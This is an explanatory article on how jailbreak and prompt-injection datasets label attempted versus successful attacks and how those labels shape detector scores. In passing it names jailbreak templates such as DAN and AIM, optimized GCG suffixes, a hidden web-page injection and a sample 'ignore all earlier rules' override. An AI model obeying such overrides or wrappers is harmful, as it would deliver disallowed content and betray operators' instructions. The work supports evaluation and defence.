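# Attempted and successful jailbreaks: how safety datasets label them and what detectors learn

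## What is the difference between an attempted and a successful jailbreak?

Chatbot companies train language models to decline some requests, such as those for help with violence, fraud or weapons. A reply that declines to help is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a language model produce content that its safety rules forbid. It usually combines a harmful request, called the payload, with some wrapping meant to get it answered, such as a role-play or an odd encoding. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the wrapping an exploit and focus on exploits that work with any payload, because users can share and reuse them.

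The target model is the model that receives the prompt. Many operators pair it with a detector, a classifier that flags jailbreaks so that the operator can block or review them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, distinguishes detectors that inspect the prompt before the target model runs, detectors that use the model's internal features (its activations) during the run, and detectors that check the response afterwards. A guard model is a detector made by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) to judge prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

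Whoever builds a dataset for training or testing jailbreak detectors must decide which examples to label positive. An attempt label is positive when the user tries to obtain disallowed content, whatever the model answers. A success label is positive only when the model responds with disallowed content that serves the request. The labels differ on failed attempts, which the model refused or answered harmlessly. Models refuse most attacks, so the choice of label affects a large share of a typical dataset.

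### Three questions inside one word

Published definitions tend to classify a prompt as a jailbreak by the attacker's intent, whether or not it works. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak in its glossary of attacks on machine learning as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) also defines a jailbreak by the attacker's goal, and then lists three outcomes. The model may give way and do what the attacker wanted, give way and do something else, as when an attack meant to extract hidden instructions only makes it stop producing text, or resist the attack. But the paper also describes a model that gives way as one that "has been jailbroken". It therefore uses the noun for every attempt and the verb only for successful ones, so a dataset of "jailbreaks" could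 reasonably contain all attempts or only those that worked.

It helps to split "jailbreak" into three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the user uses a trick to get it answered, and whether the output is disallowed.

A request can be harmful without any trick. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. This request passes the first test but not the second. The consortium MLCommons builds its jailbreak benchmark around this distinction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard, which is the kind of harm at stake, from the attack, which is the mechanism that tries to bring it about. Each harmful request goes to a system in plain form and again after a jailbreak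 technique has transformed it. Across eight open-weight systems, the plain requests drew unsafe responses 11.08% of the time and the transformed ones 18.65%. Both figures may be somewhat high because the automated judges tended to call safe responses unsafe, but the systems clearly produced some disallowed output without a trick.

A jailbreak trick can also carry a harmless request. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built a training set with all four combinations of direct or adversarial phrasing and harmful or benign content. Without the benign adversarial prompts, a detector could score well by recognizing the adversarial phrasing and ignoring the request itself. Target models may take the same shortcut. Three of the larger systems that Maple and colleagues tested produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than on plain requests, and one explanation they offer is that the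 trick itself triggered the refusal. They say the models may also have been genuinely robust or unable to interpret the transformed prompts, or the judges may have made errors.

Whether a plain harmful request counts as an attempted jailbreak is partly a matter of convention. The user is trying to obtain disallowed content, so the attempt label is positive, though a stricter usage would reserve "jailbreak" for prompts that use a trick. Even within one corpus, the same label can mean different things. Mishra and colleagues took their prompt labels from existing datasets, and note that "malicious" meant a harmful instruction in one source and a prompt injection (text meant to override an application's instructions) in two others.

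The output needs its own definition because refusal and harmlessness are different properties. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, an example from *WildGuard*, a model gives a harmless answer whether it explains the command or mistakes the request for a violent one and refuses. An answer can also include a refusal and still be harmful. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts usable help towards a harmful goal as compliance even if the model adds a warning, declines elsewhere in the same answer, or runs out of space before finishing.

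There is less agreement on how much a response must help the user to count as a successful jailbreak. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) requires that the model not refuse and that its output be harmful, highly relevant to the request, and detailed and accurate enough to act on, so factually wrong instructions don't count. Mishra and colleagues ask their judge, the person or model that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded, a looser question, which is whether the response complies with a malicious intent. Under that criterion, a response that complies but gives wrong instructions could count as a success.

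### Intent against output

Crossing the user's intent with the model's output gives four cases.

| | Disallowed output | No disallowed output |
|---|---|---|
| **User seeks disallowed content** | Answered attack: a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the model starts listing steps. | Refused attack: a user asks the same thing, and the model declines. |
| **User does not seek it** | Disallowed output that nobody sought: a user remarks that the thumbscrew is an old torture instrument, and the model describes the injuries in detail. | Ordinary chat: a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the model gives the command. |

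The attempt label is positive for every attack, whether or not the model answers it. The success label is positive only when the model answers the attack with disallowed output that serves the request. Every success is therefore also an attempt, so switching a dataset from attempt labels to success labels can change positives to negatives, but not negatives to positives.

The thumbscrew case appears in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft study. Annotators graded 1,250 prompts and their responses separately on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The thumbscrew prompt was a single historical statement, which they graded 0. The response described crushed fingers and broken bones, and they graded it 2 for violence. In 40 exchanges (an exchange is a prompt and its response, judged as one unit), the response was more severe than the prompt, and 32 of those began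 with a prompt graded safe in every category. Of those 32 responses, 29 reached only severity 1 and the other three reached severity 2. Whether a factual account of a torture device should count as disallowed depends on the policy.

When a model gives a harmful response but the user made no harmful request, neither the attempted nor the successful jailbreak label applies. A filter for harmful output would still flag the response. "The response is harmful" and "the jailbreak succeeded" are therefore slightly different labels, though a judge who reads only the response cannot always tell them apart.

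Hu and colleagues' totals give 109 exchanges in which both the prompt and the response are harmful, 745 in which only the prompt is, 32 in which only the response is, and 364 in which neither is. These counts fit the table only loosely, because the annotators graded the content of the text rather than the intent behind it. For example, a sentence about an armour-piercing ammunition test counts as a harmful prompt even though its author asks for nothing forbidden. The annotators also wrote the prompts themselves, to cover the severity levels, so the proportions don't show how common each kind of exchange is in ordinary traffic.

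### One prompt, two models

Mishra and colleagues use the Wi-Fi question to show why the prompt alone cannot determine the success label. Model A declines to help with someone else's network and instead addresses a user locked out of their own. Model B replies "Sure!" and starts giving steps. The prompt and the user's intent are the same in both exchanges, so both are labeled as attempts, but only the exchange with Model B is labeled a success.

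In symbols, let *p* be a prompt and *m* a target model, and let 1 mean positive and 0 negative. The attempt label is *y*(*p*), a function of the prompt alone. The success label is *y*(*p*, *m*), a function of the prompt and the target model. For the Wi-Fi prompt:

- *y*(*p*) = 1
- *y*(*p*, A) = 0
- *y*(*p*, B) = 1

Since every success is an attempt, *y*(*p*, *m*) cannot exceed *y*(*p*). An attempt fails when *y*(*p*) = 1 and *y*(*p*, *m*) = 0. The attack success rate, a common score for target models, is the average of *y*(*p*, *m*) over a set of prompts with *y*(*p*) = 1.

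In practice, whether a jailbreak succeeds depends heavily on the model *m*. Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, and at least one model responded harmfully to 509 of them. Of those 509 prompts, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model, and only 18 did from all seven. Hu and colleagues gave the same 600 public prompts to six other models and used a GPT-5 grader to label the responses. The share labeled harmful ranged from 8.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 20.2% for grok-4.

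When a developer updates a model, *m* changes, which could change every success label in a dataset. In their work on changing jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts shifts over time but each prompt's label stays the same. This is reasonable for the attempt label, *y*(*p*), as long as the rules about what is disallowed do not change. For the success label, *y*(*p*, *m*), it holds only while the target model is frozen, which they also assume. After an update, the attempt labels still apply, but the old success labels describe a model that may no longer be in service, so someone has to collect new responses and judge them.

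Even *y*(*p*, *m*) simplifies a little. Language models usually sample their output, so the same model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Wang and colleagues accordingly define the attacker's aim as a probability. With *r* for a response that the model samples and *g* for the attacker's harmful objective, the attacker looks for the prompt that maximises

Pr[ judge(*r*, *g*) = true ].

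A dataset that stores one response per prompt records a single sample from the model's distribution of responses. If a model complies with an attack one time in ten, a single sample has a 90% chance of showing a failed attempt, which makes the attack look harmless even though it sometimes works.

The target of an attack may also include a detector that guards the model. In that case, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector lets the exchange through and the judge finds the response harmful. The same prompt to the same language model can therefore be labeled a success without the detector and a failure with it.

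A detector that reads only the prompt must disagree with one of the two success labels, because it receives identical input in the Model A and Model B cases and returns the same verdict for both. At best, it can estimate how likely a given model is to comply. Piet and colleagues avoid this problem for their prompt-reading detector, which is meant to block jailbreaks before the model runs. They require it to catch every successful jailbreak but let it label failed attempts as either benign or malicious. Their second system, a monitor that can also read the response, looks only for successful jailbreaks.

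### Scoring a detector

Five measures recur in tests of detectors:

- Recall is the share of positive cases that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive.
- The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the detector flags.
- AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the detector's threshold moves, and it equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.
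- AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds.

AUROC and AUPRC need no fixed threshold, but they behave differently when positives are rare, as successful jailbreaks tend to be. In a set of 10,000 exchanges with 360 successes, about the same share as in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues (3.6%), a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch 324 successes and raise 482 false alarms. Its precision would be about 40%, so most of its flags would be wrong. AUROC is calculated from recall and the false positive rate, so it can be high even when precision is this low. AUPRC takes precision into account, which is why Mishra and colleagues prefer it. A detector that ranks exchanges at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, but its AUPRC is close to the share of positives, which is about 0.036 in their corpus. An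 AUPRC of 0.4 would therefore be poor on a balanced test set but more than ten times the chance level on theirs.

For all five measures, the label determines what counts as a positive. If a detector flags the Wi-Fi question before it reaches Model A, the flag is correct under the attempt label but a false alarm under the success label.

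## What do the main safety datasets label?

Some safety datasets label prompts, and others label responses, exchanges or whole conversations. They also differ in what the annotator read and in what counts as a positive. These choices matter most for failed jailbreak attempts, which are positives in one dataset and negatives, along with ordinary chat, in another.

### Labels on the prompt alone

ToxicChat contains 10,166 opening messages from conversations that people had with a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in the spring of 2023. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to label only toxicity in ToxicChat. In an initial trial of 720 messages, four researchers noticed that some users were trying to trick the chatbot into toxic output with harmless-looking text, so they added a second label, "jailbreaking", for these messages.

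ToxicChat's jailbreaking label marks attempts in a strict sense, because the message must use a trick. A blunt request for toxic content would be labeled toxic but not jailbreaking. The label doesn't depend on Vicuna's reply, so a trick that Vicuna refused gets the same label as one that worked. Lin and colleagues report that 1.78% of the messages, or about 180, are jailbreaking.

One of their experiments fits this reading of the label. A toxicity classifier given only the users' messages caught 83.5% of the jailbreaking ones. One given only Vicuna's replies caught 54.4%, and one given both caught 82.8%. Adding the replies did not improve detection, as one would expect if the label depends on the message alone.

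ToxicChat's negatives are less certain than its positives. Of the 7,599 messages in the first batch, the researchers treated 4,668 as non-toxic without reading them because Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, scored them below about 0.04. Judging by the trial, this cut-off misses about one toxic message in 48. But that estimate is for toxicity in general, and the filter could miss a larger share of jailbreaks because people write them to look harmless. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the jailbreaking messages.

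JailbreakHub, which Xinyue Shen and colleagues compiled from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, also labels prompts. A prompt is positive if its author wrote it to get round a model's safeguards. The entries don't include responses. Many are reusable templates, such as the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) role-play, to which a user adds a request, so an entry can be positive without containing a harmful request.

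A positive label of this kind is only weak evidence of whether the prompt works. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports that DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations in a red-teaming exercise (an organized attempt to make a model misbehave) at Sapienza University of Rome.

### Labels on what the model did

BeaverTails contains more than 330,000 question-answer pairs. Human annotators read each question and answer together and mark the pair as unsafe if it falls under any of 14 harm categories. A harmful question followed by a refusal is labeled safe, so failed jailbreak attempts become negatives. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used a test split with 1,733 harmful responses and 1,288 unharmful ones. The safety label alone does not show how many of the 1,288 were refused attacks and how many were harmless answers to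 harmless questions.

The BeaverTails label is also slightly broader than a success label because it covers harmful answers that the user didn't ask for, such as the response to the thumbscrew remark.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to labeling only whether an attack succeeded. It contains 100 requests for harmful behavior and an archive of attacks that try to get them answered. Each record in the archive contains the goal, the full attack prompt, the target model's response and a true-or-false field called "jailbroken". A judge model, Llama-3-70B, fills in that field by comparing the response with the goal. Every record is an attack, so "false" marks a failed attack rather than an innocent prompt.

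The labels also depend on which judge assigns them. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 exchanges. A simple search for set phrases matched the majority vote on 56.0% of the exchanges, GPT-4 on 90.3% and Llama-3-70B on 90.7%. They chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, whereas OpenAI can change GPT-4 at any time.

Each verdict applies to only one target model. A popular jailbreak template called AIM succeeded on 90% of the goals with Vicuna and on none with Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The same prompts are therefore mostly labeled as successful in Vicuna's file and all labeled as failed in the other models' files. The verdict also depends on the benchmark's default settings, under which the target model gives its single most likely response rather than a random sample, and stops after 150 tokens (word fragments). A response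 that would have turned harmful after that point could be recorded as a failed attempt.

Anthropic's red-team transcripts also consist entirely of attempts, but these are rated for success. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make chatbots say harmful things in conversation. They released 38,961 of these attacks. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful").

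In this dataset, attackers rated their own conversations. They had seen the whole conversation and knew what the attack was meant to achieve, which a later judge has to infer. But each rating is one person's opinion, and Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the ratings largely reflect how those workers used the scale.

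Converting these ratings to a yes-or-no success label requires a cut-off. If only a 0 counts as failure, a barely successful attack gets the same label as a complete success. The ratings pool attacks on twelve models, of three sizes and four types, and 17,739 of the attacks targeted one of them. Workers saw two candidate replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one. This gave them twice as many chances to find harmful behavior, so their success rates should be higher than against a chatbot that gives one reply.

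The transcripts can also be used only as a source of attempted jailbreaks. The HELM Safety leaderboard takes a fixed set of prompts from them, collects new responses and has a safety classifier judge each one, according to Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry *Anthropic Red Team*. The entry lists 995 items and 81 test subjects. The classifier's judgments replace the workers' ratings, which applied to Anthropic's 2022 models.

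### Separate labels for prompt and response

WildGuardMix labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. For the test set of 1,725 exchanges, Rao and colleagues showed annotators the prompt and response together but told them to judge each independently. Annotators had to identify the core request in adversarial prompts, so the prompt label depends on that request and not on how it is disguised. In one worked example from the instructions, a self-described history enthusiast asks for the science of explosives in coded language. The instructions mark this prompt as not harmful, even though it looks like a jailbreak.

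The refusal label has its own rules. A response that first refuses and then gives the answer is not a refusal, while one that helps with part of a request and declines the rest is. If a user asks how to make a bomb and the model explains how to make a bath bomb, the response counts as (incorrect) compliance. The attack has still failed. Feng and colleagues counted 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, and 2,294 of them complied without being harmful. (None was both a refusal and harmful, an imbalance that affects what a detector learns.)

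WildGuardMix does not label whether a jailbreak succeeded, but a user can approximate this by counting a jailbreak as successful when both the prompt and the response are labeled harmful. The match is inexact because annotators judged the response without regard to the prompt, so they did not check whether the harmful content fulfilled the request.

Even this is often impossible in the training data, because 48,783 of the 86,759 items are prompts without a response. Rao and colleagues obtained most of the responses to synthetic prompts by telling a model either to refuse or to comply. A detector can learn from these pairs what a harmful answer looks like, but they don't show what the model would have done without that instruction, so they don't measure *y*(*p*, *m*).

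The training labels also come from several sources. GPT-4 checked the labels on most of the synthetic exchanges. For 1,888 prompts from real conversations, Rao and colleagues relied on OpenAI's moderation service, which labeled half of them harmful and half benign. On ToxicChat, that service flagged only 10.5% of the jailbreaking messages. Some of the 944 "benign" real prompts could therefore be jailbreaks that it missed, although these prompts are a small part of the dataset.

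In Nvidia's Aegis 2.0, at least three annotators judged each conversation as a whole in a single vote, and the majority verdict became the prompt's label. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) gives as its reason that a jailbreak prompt can look safe when an annotator checks it against a list of harm categories, even though it draws out a harmful response.

The response gets its label in a second step. If the annotators voted the conversation safe, the response is also labeled safe. If they voted it unsafe, three language models label the response by majority vote. Ghosh and colleagues added this step because the prompt may have caused the unsafe vote, and the response may be a refusal, which should count as safe. A failed jailbreak attempt is therefore normally labeled as an unsafe prompt with a safe response.

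The Aegis 2.0 prompt label is close to an attempt label, but under this rule it can also depend on the response. The historical remark that prompted the description of thumbscrew injuries would be labeled unsafe if annotators objected to that description, but safe if the reply had been milder. A well-disguised attack that the model declined might be labeled a safe conversation, and the data would then contain no record of the attempt.

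Ghosh and colleagues' results show how much the second step matters. They trained one guard model with the jury's response labels and another with the conversation vote as the label for both prompt and response. On WildGuardMix's test responses, the first model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.753 and the second's was 0.511. On prompts from the same test set, the scores were 0.816 and 0.787. The conversation vote was a tolerable label for prompts but a poor one for responses, presumably because it marked refusals of harmful requests as unsafe.

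However, Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury's models and instructions by how well the verdicts correlated with those of the WildGuard detector, so the two datasets' labels for harmful responses are related, and the jury is not an independent check on other datasets. Feng and colleagues also report that 1,112 of the 1,964 items in the Aegis 2.0 test set have only a prompt label. That leaves 852 items for comparing attempts with successes, 394 of which have harmful responses.

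### Attempt detection on successful attacks

The Sapienza dialogues include both attempted and successful jailbreaks, and the way their creators tested a detector on them shows how easily the two can be confused. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a chatbot trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 adversarial conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages in each. Every conversation is an attempt, including 110 in which the student used no recognizable technique. The attack succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%) and failed in the other 1,179.

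The team then tested GPT-5 on what they called "jailbreaking attempt detection". They gave it only the user's turns and asked it to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". This setup suits an attempt label, because the input doesn't show whether the model complied. But the team drew the test cases from the 185 successful conversations. They removed the attacks on the system's own instructions, which left 91 conversations, or 6.7% of the corpus.

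On those 91 conversations, GPT-5 detected 60 attacks (65.9%) without the team's taxonomy of jailbreak techniques and 71 (78.0%) when its instructions included the taxonomy. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed 2 it had previously caught.

These figures measure recall on successful attacks against one model. Recall on all attempts could be higher if the failed attacks were mostly crude and easy to recognize, or lower if many of them failed because they used an obscure encoding that Minerva couldn't decode and GPT-5 would also miss. The failed attempts were available, and testing on them would have shown whether recall was higher or lower.

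The test also had no negative examples, so it could not measure a false positive rate. A detector that labeled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. This makes the improvement from the taxonomy hard to interpret. A list of techniques might help GPT-5 recognize real attacks, or it might just make GPT-5 more likely to report a technique in any conversation. Including ordinary Italian conversations would have helped show which explanation was right.

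### Prompt injection is a third thing

The attacks that Giarrusso and colleagues removed were attempts to defeat the system's instructions. In one task, Minerva had instructions to keep a certain word secret, and the student tried to extract it. A student who succeeds has overridden the developer's instructions, but the output is a harmless word. The team left these attacks out because they considered malicious intent subjective in such cases.

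Prompt injection datasets label this kind of override. The one published by the software company deepset marks short texts as either injections or legitimate inputs. The labels concern whose instructions the model should follow, so the content an injection asks for can be harmless. For example, hidden text on a web page might tell an AI assistant to recommend a certain brand of kettle. This is an injection, even though a kettle recommendation is not disallowed content. The user here isn't the attacker and may never see the hidden text.

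The Wi-Fi question, by contrast, asks for disallowed help but does not try to override anyone's instructions, so an injection dataset could reasonably label it legitimate. Neither label implies the other, but some texts are both jailbreaks and injections, such as a command to ignore all earlier rules and explain how to build a weapon.

Injections can also fail, since an assistant may read the hidden text without following it. A dataset that contains only the texts therefore records attempted injections. Identifying the successful ones would require the application's instructions, the model's output and a judge to check whether the model obeyed.

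### What a merged "jailbreak" column loses

Developers often combine datasets to get more training data than any single source offers. A dataset card hosted by AlphaNeural describes GuardEval, which groups BeaverTails, ToxicChat and WildGuard in a subset for general safety and toxicity. Bud Ecosystem's *We Just Released the World’s Largest Open Dataset for AI Guardrails* announces a collection of 4,495,893 samples, with a single category for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Combining datasets does no harm if the original labels are kept, but it causes problems when someone maps them all to one yes-or-no column.

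Suppose every source contained the Wi-Fi question and Model A's refusal. WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 would probably label the prompt positive. ToxicChat's jailbreaking label would be negative because the user didn't use a trick. BeaverTails would label the pair safe, JailbreakBench would mark the attack as failed, and deepset's collection would label the question legitimate. A merged column would then contain the same text as both a positive and a negative, even though each label was correct under its source's rule.

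The zeros in such a column are especially hard to interpret. In ToxicChat, a zero means that the annotators saw no trick, while in JailbreakBench it means that a real attack failed against a particular model. If the merged file keeps only the prompts, a failed attack from JailbreakBench looks like harmless text, because the file no longer includes the response and the name of the target model, which would explain the label.

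The datasets also share sources. Aegis 2.0 includes prompts from Anthropic's conversation data and Shen and colleagues' DAN collection, among others. WildGuardMix includes prompts from Anthropic's red-team data and the first Aegis dataset. The same prompt can therefore appear in a merged corpus several times, labeled under different rules, or in both the training and test data.

A safer merge would keep separate columns for a harmful request, a trick, an override of instructions, a refusal and a harmful response, along with the name of the target model. Many cells would be empty, as they already are for the prompt-only items in Aegis 2.0. Leaving them empty, rather than entering zeros, would keep developers from assuming that someone had made those judgments.

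### Practice in 2026

Recent guard models separate many of these labels. GLiGuard, a small guard model (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), has separate outputs for prompt safety, response safety, refusal, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. An operator can combine these outputs using fixed rules.

Those rules can undo the separation. One rule marks a prompt unsafe whenever GLiGuard detects a jailbreak strategy, so a harmless request inside a role-play could be marked unsafe. WildGuardMix, which GLiGuard was trained on, labels such prompts as benign. Another rule marks any response with a detected refusal as safe, which would be wrong for a response that refuses and then helps anyway. Zaratiana and colleagues used neither rule for their main results. They combined the safety verdict with the harm categories, because this gave the best average F1 score.

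Zaratiana and colleagues list three levels for Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of guard models: safe, controversial and unsafe. The middle level is for content on which policies differ. Most test sets have only two labels, so testers have to count "controversial" as either safe or unsafe, and that choice can change whether a borderline prompt counts as a detected attempt. Qwen3Guard also has a jailbreak category, which applies only to the user's input. IBM's Granite Guardian likewise treats jailbreaking as a risk in the user's prompt. Both systems use "jailbreak" to mean an attempt, and a successful one shows up as a harmful response.

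Research on attacks is often less explicit about its labels. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that judged the responses, and 23 gave none. Fourteen papers used lists of refusal phrases, sometimes along with other methods. A judge that relies only on such a list counts every response without a listed phrase as a success, including harmless ones such as instructions for a bath bomb. The review's literature search dates from June 2025, so later papers are not included.

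The table below compares the datasets' labeling rules. For datasets without responses, the last column gives the label an attempt receives whether or not it would have worked.

| Dataset | Unit labeled | What the annotator saw | Rule for a positive | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (jailbreaking label) | First user message | The message | The user tries to trick the chatbot into toxic output | Positive |
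| JailbreakHub | Prompt | The prompt | Its author wrote it to get round a model's safeguards | Positive; no response recorded |
| Anthropic red-team transcripts | Conversation | The whole conversation, as the attacker | No fixed rule; the attacker rates success from 0 to 4 | Low rating |
| BeaverTails | Question-answer pair | Question and answer | The pair falls under any of 14 harm categories | Negative |
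| JailbreakBench attack records | Attack on one target model | Goal and response, read by a judge model | The response fulfils the harmful goal | Kept and marked false |
| WildGuardMix | Prompt and response, separately | Both, with instructions to judge each independently (test set) | Prompt: the core request is harmful. Response: the content is harmful | Prompt positive, response negative |
| Aegis 2.0 | Conversation, then response | The conversation; for responses in unsafe conversations, a jury of three models | Prompt: people vote the conversation unsafe. Response: the jury also finds it harmful | Normally prompt positive, response negative |
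| Sapienza dialogues | Conversation | The conversation | The student achieves the assigned goal | Kept as unsuccessful, but left out of the detection test |
| deepset's prompt injections | Short text | The text | The text tries to override an application's instructions | Positive if it is an injection; no response recorded |

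## How reliably can each label be assigned?

To assign an attempt label, an annotator has to infer what the user wants, and to assign a success label, decide whether the response provides it. Annotators agree fairly well on both labels in clear cases and much less in borderline ones, even for success labels, where they can read the response rather than guess the user's purpose. The reliability of either label therefore depends heavily on how many borderline cases a dataset contains and how precise its labeling rule is.

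### Reading a purpose from a prompt

A novelist and a burglar could use the same words to ask how a character picks a lock, and security researchers and criminals may want the same exploit. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) deliberately includes such requests. Each of its prompt sets has a benign, a malicious and a dual-use prompt on one topic. Four computer science students checked, among other things, that the dual-use prompt had both plausible benign and plausible malicious uses. If a prompt passes that check, a labeler cannot tell from its text alone whether it is an attempted jailbreak, so a dataset with a yes-or-no label needs a convention for such prompts.

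Many dataset papers report how often their annotators agreed, but not always on the same label. For a trial of 720 ToxicChat messages, Lin and colleagues report 96.11% agreement on toxicity but give no separate figure for the jailbreaking label. For the rest of the data, two annotators saw each message and discussed conflicts until they agreed, so the final labels don't show which messages were difficult.

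Raw agreement also looks high whenever positives are rare. Only 7.22% of the trial messages were toxic. Two annotators who each flagged 7.22% of messages at random would agree on about 86.6% of them, mostly by both leaving a message unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the 96.11% is an average over pairs of annotators, ToxicChat's kappa for toxicity is about 0.71. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, reports lower raw agreement on whether a prompt is harmful, at 94.4% of 500 prompts, but a higher kappa of 0.82, because its labels are more evenly balanced.

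Agreement is lower on prompts chosen for being hard. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, then selected the remaining prompts to which the classifiers gave a 35–65% probability of harm. Of these prompts, 70.1% are labelled adversarial in WildGuardMix. Annotators read only the prompt, described the user's intent in one sentence and rated the harm on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.55 after the ratings were reduced to safe or harmful.

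Ferrao and colleagues' new labels matched WildGuardMix's original ones on only 72% of the prompts, and most of the mismatches involved adversarial prompts. The researchers had selected the prompts for their difficulty, and their own annotators often disagreed with each other, so the result doesn't mean that 28% of WildGuardMix is mislabeled. But jailbreak detectors need good labels most for adversarial prompts.

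Some datasets avoid judging intent by labeling what the text asks for. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) separates requests for working code from requests for security knowledge by majority vote of five model judges. It calculates agreement only on the 2,488 prompts for which all five judges returned a valid label, which leaves out about a fifth of the 3,133 prompts. This rule is easier to apply consistently than a judgment of intent, but it gives a penetration tester and a criminal the same label if they both ask for a working exploit.

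### From non-refusal to usable help

It is relatively easy to judge whether a model refused. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement on explicit refusals ranged from a kappa of 0.74 to 0.82 across three pairs of annotators. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.61 for substantive help, which annotators had to distinguish from cautious partial compliance.

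Early jailbreak research relied on judging whether a model refused, which is easier than judging whether its response helped with the harmful request. The 2023 paper on GCG, an attack that appends optimized strings to a prompt, counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. This test is quick and repeatable, but a response can pass it without containing any help.

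Later criteria for success were stricter. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt sorted responses into those that refused or stayed harmless, those that gave an on-topic answer to the harmful request, and those that were unclear. An off-topic answer no longer counted as a success, but an on-topic answer could still have too little detail to be useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) therefore introduced an evaluator meant to measure how useful a response would be to an attacker. It gives refusals a score of zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are.

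*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a successful response must be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to act on. Its evaluator, SEAV, breaks a response into steps, checks each one by web search and then checks whether the steps can be done in the order given.

Not all criteria have become stricter. JailbreakRadar, a 2025 benchmark, requires a response to be relevant and to add something beyond repeating the prompt. But it accepts responses that express willingness to provide the information without providing it.

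### One question, two bad answers

A model could answer the question about getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi with a vague reply, such as "Sure! Find the network, get past the password with a suitable tool, and connect." It could also give a wrong one, such as "Sure! The password is always the network's name spelled backwards." Both replies comply with the request but are useless for getting online.

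| Rule for success | Vague reply | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no refusal phrase | Success | Success |
| Complies and stays on topic | Probably success | Probably success |
| Is specific and convincing | Failure | Success, if the judge believes it |
| Is correct and usable | Failure | Failure |

Replies like these are common enough to change published results. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, five graduate students judged responses from four target models to 200 harmful requests, each disguised by five attack methods. Averaged over the 20 combinations of attack and model, they judged 11% of attacks successful. The average was 70% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, 39% by a GPT-4 judge that rated harmfulness, and 21% by StrongREJECT. It was only 2% by OpenAI's moderation service, so automatic methods can also undercount successes. The paper's own automatic evaluator,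 which also sorted failures by cause, commonly classed them as unhelpful, meaning too thin to act on, and seldom as incorrect.

Even with a fixed criterion, the measured success rate depends on how partial answers are counted. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated an attack called LAA on GPT-3.5-Turbo. JailbreakBench's judge counted 93% of the attempts as successes. The JADES evaluator counted 69%, of which 14% were full successes and 55% were partial, as percentages of all attempts. A paper could report 93%, 69% or 14% as the attack success rate.

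Stricter rules remove many false successes, but they are harder to apply. Wu and colleagues used SEAV to recheck samples of earlier successes from four public benchmarks, and on three of them it reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% as invalid. They also collected 154 responses that models had deliberately written to look harmful but be wrong. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of these as successes. SEAV did better than the alternatives but still accepted 42.2%. Wu and colleagues did not verify that every response was wrong, so some of the acceptances may be correct.

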